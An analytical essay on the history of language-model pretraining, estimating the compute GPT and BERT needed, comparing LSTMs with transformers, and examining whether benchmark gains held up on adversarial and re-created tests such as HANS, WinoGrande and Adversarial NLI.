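GPT and BERT were trained on books and Wikipedia, which had been available to researchers for years. One team had pretrained and fine-tuned a whole network in 2015, and in 2016 Google trained a language model with about as much computing power as GPT needed. Some of the gains of 2018 could therefore have come two years earlier, though probably not the largest ones, because they depended on the transformer.

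### Earlier attempts

In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained a network on Wikipedia to distinguish real stretches of text from copies in which a random word replaced the middle one. According to *BERT*, their method pretrained only the word vectors.

*Skip-Thought Vectors* (2015) applied the idea to whole sentences. A recurrent network turned a sentence from a book into a vector, and two more networks learned to generate the previous and next sentences from that vector. The training text was the book collection that GPT later used, which contains 74 million sentences according to *Rethinking Skip-thought* (2017).

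For each new task, the researchers froze the sentence network and trained only a linear classifier on its vectors. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this gave an F1 of 82.0, almost the same as GPT's 82.3 three years later. But about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 80. The method also compressed each sentence into one vector before comparing the two, so the classifier could not match individual words. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* still used these frozen vectors in 2018.

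Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, came closest to the later method. They pretrained an LSTM and then fine-tuned all its weights on a labelled task. One version learned to predict the next word, and another learned to read a document and reproduce it. These are their error rates on the IMDb film reviews:

| Starting point for the LSTM | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 13.5% |
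| Word vectors from word2vec | 10.0% |
| Trained to predict the next word | 7.6% |
| Trained to reproduce the review | 7.2% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the error for next-word prediction is 9.0%.) Pretraining also made the LSTM easier to train. Without it, training broke down when Dai and Le enlarged the network.

Dai and Le's 2015 paper, "Semi-supervised Sequence Learning", used little text by later standards. IMDb's 75,000 training reviews average 241 words, or about 18 million words in total, compared with 3.3 billion for BERT. More text helped. On a set of short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the error fell from 20.3% to 18.6% when they pretrained on IMDb reviews as well, and to 16.7% with 7.9 million Amazon reviews. But they only classified single texts and did not try entailment or question answering. They also suspected that predicting the next word was too short-term an objective,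 which would not have encouraged others to build a larger language model.

*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) extended the approach to networks that turn one text into another, such as translation systems, by initializing both the encoder and the decoder with the weights of pretrained language models.

The same year, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained much larger LSTMs. Their best one had about a billion parameters, though 820 million of those were in the output layer, which covered a vocabulary of 793,471 words. They lowered the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

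Jozefowicz and colleagues expected that better language models might help with question answering, translation and summarisation, but reported no results on such tasks. ELMo applied a language model to tasks of this kind two years later, using the same training text and a network based on theirs with half the dimensions. A lack of text or computing power therefore cannot explain the delay.

### How much computing power it took

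Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the cost of training a transformer as

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Google trained the larger BERT for a million updates, each on 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion token positions. This gives 6 × 340 million × 131 billion = 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The true number is probably lower, because Google used sequences of only 128 tokens for the first 90% of the updates. If those updates also contained 256 sequences each, BERT processed 43 billion positions and needed about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

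OpenAI reported that it trained GPT for a month on eight GPUs (graphics processors), each running at about a third of its top speed of 12 trillion operations per second. That comes to 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Jozefowicz and colleagues trained their best models for three weeks on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs, which have a top speed of about 4.3 trillion operations per second. If these also ran at a third of their top speed, they performed 32 × 4.3 × 10¹² × ⅓ × 1.8 million seconds = 8.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the same as GPT's total. The real figure may be lower, since coordinating 32 GPUs wastes time. Dai and Le used about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations to pretrain on IMDb, less than a hundredth of GPT's total, by a rough count that leaves out the output layer.

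The next table estimates how many consumer graphics cards a laboratory would have needed to do the same work in 30 days, again at a third of top speed. The speeds and launch prices are approximate.

| Card | Top speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Price | Cards for GPT | Cards for the larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 680, 2012 | 3.1 | 2 GB | $500 | 31 | About 100 |
| Titan X, 2015 | 6.1 | 12 GB | $1,000 | 16 | About 50 |

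The graphics cards to train GPT would have cost about $16,000 in either 2012 or 2015, not including the computers. Memory was a bigger problem in 2012. The usual training method stores four numbers for each parameter, which are its value, the current correction, and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, a network of GPT's size needs 1.8 GB before it processes any text, and the larger BERT needs 5.4 GB. A team in 2012 would have had to split the network across cards, with little software to help. By 2015 GPT would have fitted on one card, and many laboratories could have afforded to train it.

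### Text and tests

Researchers had plenty of raw text well before 2018. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), by Collobert, Weston and others, cites 2008 work that used unlabelled text on the scale of a billion words. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) released a free collection of that size, which Jozefowicz and colleagues later used.

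The sentences in the Billion Word Benchmark were in random order, so a model could not learn from them how one sentence leads to the next. Jozefowicz and colleagues also updated their LSTMs using only 20 words at a time. BERT's developers considered it critical to train on whole documents. Wikipedia already supplied whole documents, and *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015) added a collection of books. However, ELMo improved results on six tasks after training on the shuffled sentences, so researchers could have made the first gains without long passages.

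The lack of large labelled tests probably mattered more before 2015. If somebody had built GPT in 2012, the obvious test of its understanding would have been RTE, where the real GPT did no better than word overlap even with the pairs from four competitions combined. Its builders might well have given up. The benefit of pretraining was much easier to see on SNLI (2015) and SQuAD (2016).

GLUE rewarded a single method for doing well on many tasks, which may have sped up later work. But it came out in spring 2018, after ELMo and ULMFiT, so it cannot have been necessary for the first successes.

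### LSTMs and transformers with equal computing power

If text, tests and computers were all available by 2016, the remaining technical obstacle was the network architecture. Two later studies compared how LSTMs and transformers improve with scale.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but stopped improving within about the first 100 tokens, while transformers kept improving with more context. This fits the results on Winograd schemas, where, without fine-tuning, LSTMs did as well as the transformers of 2018. Most Winograd schemas are a sentence or two long, while a SQuAD passage is typically longer than 100 words.

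Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power each design needs to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. They trained networks of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They measured accuracy by the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right token. No model can get the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted an estimated minimum of 1.9. For the best networks at each level of compute *C*, the remaining loss followed

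loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−α)

A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Network | α |
|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Most of the difference in α comes from replacing the LSTM with a transformer, and later refinements to the transformer add little. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gap would be about 77-fold at the scale of notable 2017 models.

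The same curves give a rough estimate of the compute an LSTM would have needed to match GPT. When the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to keep up. The 29-fold gap occurs when the transformer has used about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and GPT used over 2,000 times as many. Extending the curves that far widens the gap to about 600-fold, so the LSTM would have needed about 5 × 10²² operations, far more than any laboratory used on a language model in 2016.

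This estimate is very uncertain. The 600 falls to about 200 if the difference between the two values of α is a quarter smaller, and rises to about 2,000 if it is a quarter larger. Gundlach and colleagues found few earlier studies of how to scale LSTMs, and accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Their LSTMs also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers could use 128. A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a higher GLUE score. Still, replacing the transformer in BERT with a bidirectional LSTM lowered its F1 on SQuAD by almost 7 points, so the difference shows up on at least one test of understanding.

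The transformer could hardly have come much earlier than June 2017, because it relies on three techniques that were then recent. Researchers introduced attention for translation in 2014. Residual connections, which let each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it, date from December 2015. Layer normalisation, which keeps the size of the numbers inside the network stable, dates from July 2016. OpenAI released GPT only a year after the transformer appeared.

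### BERT on one GPU in a day

In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) asked how well a BERT-like model could do after one day of pretraining on one GPU. They allowed any raw text but no pretrained model, and started with an RTX 2080 Ti, a card released a month before BERT. At top speed, the card could perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in a day. They give the corresponding limit for BERT's original training run as 6.8 × 10²⁰, which is 136 times as much.

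The table gives scores on GLUE's development questions, without WNLI. All four networks are the size of the smaller BERT or close to it.

| Pretraining | GLUE average | MultiNLI | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 34.1 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| One day, BERT's original recipe | 52.0 | 58.7 | 50.9 | 7.3 |
| One day, improved recipe | 78.3 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| BERT as Google released it | 80.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 56.5 |

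The improved recipe recovered 93% of BERT's gain over no pretraining. It normalised each layer's input instead of its output, matched the learning rate schedule to the short training time, used larger batches, and started with sequences of common words. Better text helped much less than the new training settings. In a version of the experiment on a faster GPU, returning to Wikipedia and books lowered the average from 78.6 to 77.3, while returning to the original training settings lowered it to 50.2.

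A Titan X from 2015 could perform 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in about ten days at its peak speed. If it ran as efficiently as the newer card, someone who knew the 2022 training recipe could have come close to the smaller BERT on a single $1,000 card three years before BERT appeared. But nobody in 2015 knew that recipe. With BERT's recipe, a day of training gained only 6.5 points over no pretraining, so a small trial of the right idea could easily have looked like a failure.

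The improved recipe worked much worse on RTE. Geiping and Goldstein also trained a model with 16 times as much compute. It scored 86.5% on MultiNLI, beating the original BERT, but only 53.4% on RTE, where BERT scored 59.2%. A version of BERT trained with little compute in 2015 would thus have shown its value on SNLI but probably not on RTE.

The BabyLM Challenge limits training text instead of computing power. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) describes three tracks. In two, teams had to train a language model on a fixed collection of 10 million or 100 million words, chosen to resemble what children hear and read. In the third, teams could choose their own text, up to a size limit. According to *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), which describes one of the entries, the evaluation included 11 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE as well as tests of grammar.

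More than 30 teams took part in the challenge. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners used a modified BERT and outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Other teams did well by training on shorter sequences, or by training a small model to imitate a pretrained one. The British National Corpus had provided 100 million words of English since the 1990s, so the amount of available text was probably never the main limit. But as with the single-GPU experiment, the winners could draw on twenty-five years of research that came after the corpus.

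### What held researchers back in each period

Before 2015, graphics cards had too little memory for a network of GPT's size, few language researchers trained large networks, and the standard entailment test had too few labeled examples to show what pretraining could do.

From 2016 to mid-2017, researchers had what they needed to build something like ELMo but did not try. Those who built large language models measured perplexity, while those who worked on entailment and question answering usually reused only word vectors. Habit is the best explanation for the delay, though the evidence is indirect because it comes from ruling out a lack of text, tests or computing power. ELMo raised SQuAD scores by almost 5 points but did little for RTE, so the two-year delay slowed progress on some tests and probably made very little difference on others.

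If the scaling curves for LSTMs are roughly right, GPT and BERT could not have come before the transformer. This claim is the least certain part of this account, because nobody appears to have trained an LSTM the way OpenAI trained GPT, with the same books, the same number of operations and full fine-tuning. A direct test would train an LSTM and a transformer with that compute budget, twice each, once with methods published before 2016 as far as the design allows and once with the best methods known now. It would then fine-tune all four models on MultiNLI, SQuAD and RTE.

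GPT scored 82% on MultiNLI, while the best LSTM with ELMo in GLUE's original comparison scored 77%. Training two LSTMs at GPT's scale, one with old methods and one with current methods, could help explain the gap. If the LSTM trained with old methods came close to 82%, researchers could have made the whole jump earlier but didn't out of habit. If only the LSTM trained with current methods did, researchers had lacked knowledge of how to train large networks. If both stayed near 77%, the field needed the transformer. Each run would take a few days on one modern data-centre GPU, or somewhat longer for the LSTMs, which use such hardware less efficiently.

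## Whether the gains survived on re-created tests

To check whether pretrained transformers raised scores mainly by exploiting cues, one can compare them with older systems on versions of the tests without those cues. Researchers have made such versions in three ways:

- They alter existing questions so that a cue points to the wrong answer.
- They collect a large pool of questions and discard those that simple classifiers get right.
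- They pay people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong.

Scores nearly always drop on re-created tests, but any harder test would lower them, so a drop alone is weak evidence that a system relied on cues.

### Misleading sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembles the question without answering it. One question asks which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. Their method builds the extra sentence in four steps:

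1. Change names, numbers and other words in the question, so that Tesla becomes Tadakatsu and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. Pick a false answer of the same type, such as Chicago.
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules.
4. Have crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

The passage then ends with a statement that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. The method tests up to five such sentences on each system and keeps the most damaging one.

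Sixteen systems from before BERT averaged an F1 of 75.4 on the original passages and 36.4 on the altered ones. People fell from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because they, like the systems, were scored on the worst result from several altered versions of each passage. When one randomly chosen sentence was added instead, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged 46.6.

Only part of the progress before BERT carried over to the altered passages. Between logistic regression and ReasoNet, the best of the sixteen systems on ordinary questions, F1 rose by 31 points on the original passages but by 16 on the altered ones. In Bowman's figures, by contrast, BERT led a 2017 system by 6 points on ordinary questions and by 25 on the altered ones.

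Pretraining may not explain all of the improvement. The Mnemonic Reader network scored about 6 points higher on the altered passages than the other systems of 2017, and Jia and Liang suggest this was because it compared different parts of the passage with one another. BERT's self-attention also does this. The misleading sentences still lowered BERT's score by 23 points. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) made BERT more resistant to small numerical changes in its input, but attributes the model's higher scores on the altered passages largely to better performance on ordinary questions.

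### HANS and word overlap

HANS, which Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen released in 2019, tests whether models rely on word overlap, the shortcut that had worked so well in the 2007 entailment competition. The researchers generated 30,000 pairs of premises and hypotheses from templates. Every word of each hypothesis also appears in its premise, but the hypothesis follows only half the time. In an invented example where it doesn't follow, the premise is "The banker near the judge resigned" and the hypothesis is "The judge resigned."

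BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, answered "entailment" for almost every pair, so it was right on nearly all the pairs where the hypothesis followed from the premise and on well under a quarter of the others. Older networks failed in much the same way, so most of the lead BERT had on MultiNLI disappeared on this test. This is the best evidence that part of BERT's gain came from cues.

However, adding similar pairs to the training data was enough for BERT to get most of HANS right. MultiNLI contains few pairs in which high word overlap is misleading, so training on it did little to correct BERT's reliance on overlap. RoBERTa later did considerably better than BERT on HANS without the extra pairs, which suggests that better pretraining also reduced this reliance.

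### How AFLite filtered WinoGrande

WinoGrande is both the training set that took RoBERTa to 90.1% on the Winograd schemas and a harder test of the same kind. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected 77,000 questions from crowdworkers, and 53,000 passed a check by other workers. They used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, then had it turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a vector. Their filter, AFLite, repeats these steps:

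1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on 10,000 randomly chosen vectors.
2. Have each classifier answer the questions it was not trained on.
3. For each question, calculate the share of these classifiers that answered correctly.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as those shares are at least 75%.

AFLite stops when fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal, and it left 12,282 questions. In one pair that it removed, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A classifier can match the pleasant word, "exciting", to the balls he loves and the unpleasant word, "dull", to the blocks he ignores.

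| System | Winograd schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM language models | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| BERT, trained on Rahman and Ng's problems | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on Rahman and Ng's problems | 83.1% | 58.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| People | 96.5% | 94.0% |

RoBERTa reached 79.1% only when its training data included the easier questions that AFLite had removed from the test, which Sakaguchi and colleagues kept for training. When they trained it on only the 9,248 training questions that passed the filter, it scored at chance. With 10,234 questions picked at random from the full training set, it scored 74.7%. RoBERTa probably needed some easier examples to learn the task at all. The easier questions may have taught it cues, but cues that work only on easy questions should be of little use on a test without them.

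The filter did not remove every cue. When Elazar and colleagues retrained the model, it scored 78.3% on all the development questions but 71.5% on those whose twin sentence was still in the set, so it must have scored about 84% on the rest.

Later systems closed most of the gap between RoBERTa and people. UNICORN, trained on a collection of commonsense datasets, reached 91.2% by early 2021. Elazar and colleagues thought it impossible to judge this result without knowing what was in the collection. Kocijan and colleagues objected to the test itself because many of its questions break Levesque's rules for schemas.

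AFLite can also filter an existing test. According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), the best score on SNLI fell by 30 points after filtering.

### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would get wrong. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got the hypothesis wrong, at least two other people had to confirm the label before the example could enter the test.

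In one example, a passage reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis is that another person "laid waste to" him. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral", perhaps because it didn't recognise the idiom.

The test has three rounds:

- In round 1, writers competed against BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.
- In round 2, they faced a group of RoBERTa models, which had also trained on the questions from round 1.
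- In round 3, they faced RoBERTa models that had trained on both earlier rounds, and the passages included news, fiction and speech as well as Wikipedia.

The table gives scores on three-way questions, where chance is 33%. "Everything" means SNLI, MultiNLI, the training questions from all three rounds, and FEVER, a dataset of claims and evidence.

| Model | Trained on | MultiNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
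|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MultiNLI | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | Everything | 86.0% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | Everything | 89.6% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | Everything | 91.0% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Everything | 60.2% | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because the test included only examples it got wrong. Counting the failed attempts to fool the models gives a fairer measure. BERT's answers matched the writers' labels on 70% of all the hypotheses written in round 1, and the RoBERTa models' answers matched on about 83% in rounds 2 and 3. Writers also needed more attempts per passage in the later rounds, an average of 6.4 instead of 3.4.

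The last row of the table shows that people who avoid old cues can create new ones. On rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa did only about 2 points better with the passage than without it. A possible reason is that the model tends to answer "contradiction" when a hypothesis contains "not", so writers can cause errors by using "not" in hypotheses that follow from the passage. A model trained on enough of these questions can learn the reversed pattern. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, so the old cues no longer helped.

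Scores for models without task-specific training recovered more slowly on Adversarial NLI than on Winograd schemas. GPT-3 scored about 40% on round 3 with examples in its prompt, and Google's PaLM 2 reached about 67% in 2023. Developers of the strongest models in 2026 seldom report scores on Adversarial NLI or HANS, so these tests are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Bias against the model used to build the test

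Adversarial tests may exaggerate the weaknesses of the model they were written to fool, and the scores on Adversarial NLI support this objection. When the models are trained on all the data, RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1, where writers tried to fool BERT, but trails it by 1.8 and 3.9 points on rounds 2 and 3, where they tried to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa's lead over BERT falls from 16.4 points on round 1 to less than 1 point on each of the later rounds. RoBERTa scores higher than both models on ordinary MultiNLI, so a ranking based on rounds 2 and 3 would be misleading.

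But BERT scored below chance on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, even though nobody had chosen them to fool BERT. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found problems common to this class of models. Round 1 was an exception, since RoBERTa, with the same training data, correctly answered almost half the questions that had fooled BERT.

WinoGrande shows less bias against the model used to filter it. Its filtering algorithm, AFLite, used RoBERTa's vectors, yet RoBERTa beat BERT by 14 points on the filtered test, and the LSTM language models tested scored at chance. The filter may have narrowed RoBERTa's lead, but it did not reverse the ranking.

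### Scoring both twins together

Elazar and colleagues rescored the existing schemas, giving a model a point only if it answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Guessing each answer independently would score 25%. The fine-tuned RoBERTa that scored 89.7% on single Winograd sentences solved 79.4% of the pairs.

They used the same scoring for the partial-sentence tests described earlier. RoBERTa still solved 40.4% of the original schema pairs when both candidates were deleted and 33.9% when given only the clause containing the pronoun. On WinoGrande, the pair scores were 31.1% and 22.3%, so WinoGrande contained fewer cues than the original schemas.

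The ten-point drop on full sentences is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems. Let *R* be the share of pairs with both answers right, *W* the share with both wrong, and *a* the accuracy on single sentences. Then

*R* − *W* = 2*a* − 1

RoBERTa got 89.7% of the individual sentences right (*a*), so it must have solved at least 79.4% of the pairs (*R*). *R* could be higher only if the model got both sentences of some pairs wrong, which it never did, so *R* is 79.4%. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have solved almost the same share, 0.897² = 80.5%. The pair score better measures how many schemas RoBERTa can solve, but it doesn't reveal a new weakness.

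Elazar and colleagues then tested pretrained models without any training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the word that differs between the twins. For the trophy sentence, a model has to choose between "large" and "small" to complete the statement that the trophy is too large (or small). They concluded that all the models performed randomly. The published percentages imply these numbers of pairs for the two strongest models:

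| Model and test | Single accuracy | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Winograd | 73.9% | 44 | 48 | 0 |
| ALBERT, Winograd | 78.8% | 53 | 39 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, WinoGrande | 54.9% | 18 | 122 | 4 |
| ALBERT, WinoGrande | 58.7% | 30 | 109 | 5 |

On the Winograd schemas, RoBERTa solved 47.8% of the pairs and ALBERT, a variant of BERT from Google, solved 57.6%, both far above chance. Elazar and colleagues put more weight on WinoGrande because it has fewer cues. On WinoGrande, ALBERT solved only 20.8% of the pairs, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

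Random guessing on 144 pairs would get both answers right about 36 times and both wrong about 36 times. ALBERT got both right 30 times and both wrong 5 times. It usually chose the same word for both sentences, but when it chose different words, it was right in 30 of 35 pairs. Random guessing would do that well about once in 90,000 attempts. These models were insensitive to most WinoGrande schemas, but they were not answering at random.

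Elazar and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning supplies much of the common sense that researchers credit to pretraining. For example, a training question about something made of steel and something made of wood may teach a model that steel is hard, which helps it with a schema about a steel ball. In their experiments, ALBERT's pair score rose from 17% with no training examples to 53% with 2,000, then to 64% with 16,000. This pattern looks more like a model learning to use knowledge from pretraining, a possibility that Elazar and colleagues leave open. If the training questions mainly supplied facts, the score would probably rise more steadily, since 2,000 questions cover very few everyday facts.

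### Later models without task training

The strongest objection to this analysis is that it tested only models from 2018 and 2019. Elazar and colleagues did not test GPT-3, though they call its results impressive and consistent with their view that models should not need large training sets for schemas. GPT-3 got 88.3% of single Winograd sentences right, so it must have solved both sentences in at least about 77% of the pairs.

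*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) lists published WinoGrande scores for later models. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model scored 80.2%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt. If the whole test came in pairs, the same formula would mean that they solved at least 60% and 75% of pairs. So models can do well on WinoGrande without the 40,000 training questions that RoBERTa needed, unless their developers included such questions in other training.

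### Test questions in the pretraining text

The Winograd schemas have been online since 2011, and GPT-3's training text contained some of them. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, measured how much this kind of overlap helped BERT and RoBERTa. For each question, they searched the models' training text for sentences where the question's two main verb phrases appear in the same order, within ten words of each other. For the schema about a man who couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy, the search finds exact copies and also sentences like one about a box that nobody could lift because it was so heavy.

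| Model | Questions with overlap | Questions without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.2% of 53 | 69.5% of 220 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7% of 252 | 85.7% of 21 |

Emami and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but a standard comparison of two proportions puts them at only about 1.4 and 0.9 standard errors. For RoBERTa, one more correct answer among the 21 questions would nearly close the gap. Emami and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions with overlap may just be easier.

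Exact copies of the schemas did not seem to help RoBERTa, which scored 2.6 points lower on the questions with the closest matches than on the others. A copy of a schema doesn't show what the pronoun refers to, but a similar sentence about one person and a heavy box does. Pretraining is arguably meant to let models learn from such sentences.

Emami and colleagues collected 64,301 pronoun problems from Reddit comments outside the models' training text to reduce overlap between the two. BERT scored 67.9% on the test questions and RoBERTa 76.6%, and the remaining overlap helped them little or not at all. These scores are lower than on the Winograd schemas but well above 50%, so memorising questions can't explain most of the models' success.

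### Paraphrased WinoGrande

WinoWhat rewords WinoGrande's development questions so that the blank comes at the end and the answer stays the same. In an invented example, "Robert woke up later than Samuel, so ___ had less time to get ready" becomes "Robert woke up later than Samuel, so the one with less time to get ready was ___." Gevers and colleagues generated paraphrases with five language models, then chose and corrected them by hand. They dropped 82 faulty questions and also paraphrased 100 of the original Winograd questions.

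| Model | WinoGrande | Paraphrased | Winograd sample | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 78% | 70% | 88% | 66% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% | 86% | 58% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 69% | 58% | 82% | 58% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 63% | 52% | 79% | 49% |

Every model Gevers and colleagues tested did worse on paraphrased WinoGrande. Memorisation cannot explain this, because Pythia's training text contains none of the WinoGrande development questions. Memorisation may explain part of the larger drop on Winograd schemas. Gevers and colleagues cite estimates that Pythia's training text contains about 30% of the schemas and RedPajama, another large text collection, contains 58%.

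They suggest that the models rely on quirks of the original questions, but they changed the scoring as well as the wording. On the original questions, they compared the probability of the words after the blank with each candidate filled in, as in Trinh and Le's partial scoring. On the paraphrases, nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the two candidates, which favours common and short nouns regardless of the sentence's meaning. Dividing by each candidate's probability without the sentence, as Schwartz and colleagues did for Story Cloze, would remove much of this advantage. But word frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The largest LLaMA 2 model lost 11 points on questions about people, where the candidates are usually first names, and 4 on questions about physical objects.

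All the models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and none was among the strongest when WinoWhat appeared in 2025. Their results do not show whether 2026 models would score lower on the paraphrases than on the original sentences.

### How much of the jump survived

Three of the tests let us compare the gain on the original questions with the gain on harder ones. For SNLI, the harder questions are the one third that fastText got wrong when it was not given the premise.

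| Original and harder version | Systems compared | Gain on original | Gain on harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, with misleading sentences | 2017 network and BERT | 6 points | 25 points |
| SNLI, Hard questions | Pre-BERT network and RoBERTa | About 6 points | 12 points |
| Winograd schemas, WinoGrande | LSTM language models and RoBERTa | 26 points | 28 points |

On all three, the gain was at least as large on the harder version. On SNLI, this is partly because the older network made more errors on the Hard questions, which left more room for improvement. RoBERTa removed a little under half of the older network's errors on both the full test and the Hard questions. Not all of these gains came from pretraining, because RoBERTa also had more labelled data than the older network, and on WinoGrande it had 40,000 training questions that the LSTMs never saw. The exception is HANS, where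 BERT's lead on MultiNLI mostly disappeared. Adversarial NLI doesn't show whether the gains survived, because the study tested no network from before BERT.

Most of the jump was therefore real, in that pretrained transformers also outperformed older systems on tests where familiar cues no longer helped. At first they still did much worse than people on the harder questions, so their near-human scores on the original tests had overstated their ability. Researchers still disagree about how much of the remaining success on schemas depends on wording. Testing current models on WinoWhat with the same scoring method for both versions would help separate the effect of wording from that of scoring.

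## What a flat record allowed one to predict

In early 2018, seven years after Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas, no program had scored above 60% on the standard set. Anyone following the field could reasonably have concluded that the problem was far from solved, yet RoBERTa answered 90% of the questions correctly before the end of 2019. The step from "no progress for years" to "far from solved" depends on three premises:

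1. The score tracks ability, so a flat score means that systems are not getting closer.
2. Researchers have made a substantial effort to raise it.
3. Future methods will resemble past ones.

### Checking the premises

Some of the low scores had little to do with ability. In the 2016 contest, Denis Robert's program scored below the 45% expected from guessing. According to Artificial Detective, he had built it for two possible answers, and the organisers allowed for more than two only at short notice. BERT's failure on WNLI is a larger example, because the task format hid what the model could do. Newer tests still have this problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the programming test SWE-bench Verified, where many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

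Little effort went into Winograd schemas. Levesque and colleagues list four contestants in 2016, whereas SQuAD attracted more than 17 teams in its first year and the Kaggle science contest 780. Such neglect is common. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found that only 661 of 1,318 language benchmarks had results from three or more dates. They distinguish records that are flat because the technology has stalled from those that are flat because few people are working on the test, though a graph of the best scores looks the same in both cases.

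The premise about methods was false, since the transformer was less than a year old and nobody had yet published a pretrained one for these tests. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that experts routinely make this mistake. They know how hard their work is with current tools, so they estimate how long a goal would take with those tools. He asked how many years pass between the whole field barely managing something with neural networks and one student doing it in a week, and the most common answer was five. His evidence is a handful of replies on Twitter, and he doesn't date any particular advance, but he explains why forecasts based on current difficulty tend to predict advances too late.

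### How far seven flat years should move an estimate

Suppose an observer considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the problem is deep and needs several discoveries, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough each year, or only one ingredient is missing, and the chance is 10% a year. A flat year is likely in both cases. After *n* flat years, the odds that the problem is deep are (0.99/0.90)ⁿ to 1.

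| Flat years | Chance of this record if deep | Chance if one ingredient is missing | Belief that it is deep | Chance of a breakthrough in the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 55% | 10% |
| 7 | 93% | 48% | 66% | 8% |

Two flat years barely change the observer's beliefs, and seven flat years lower the chance of an early breakthrough only from 10% to 8%. The two-year row may fit Winograd schemas better, since few people worked on them before the contest.

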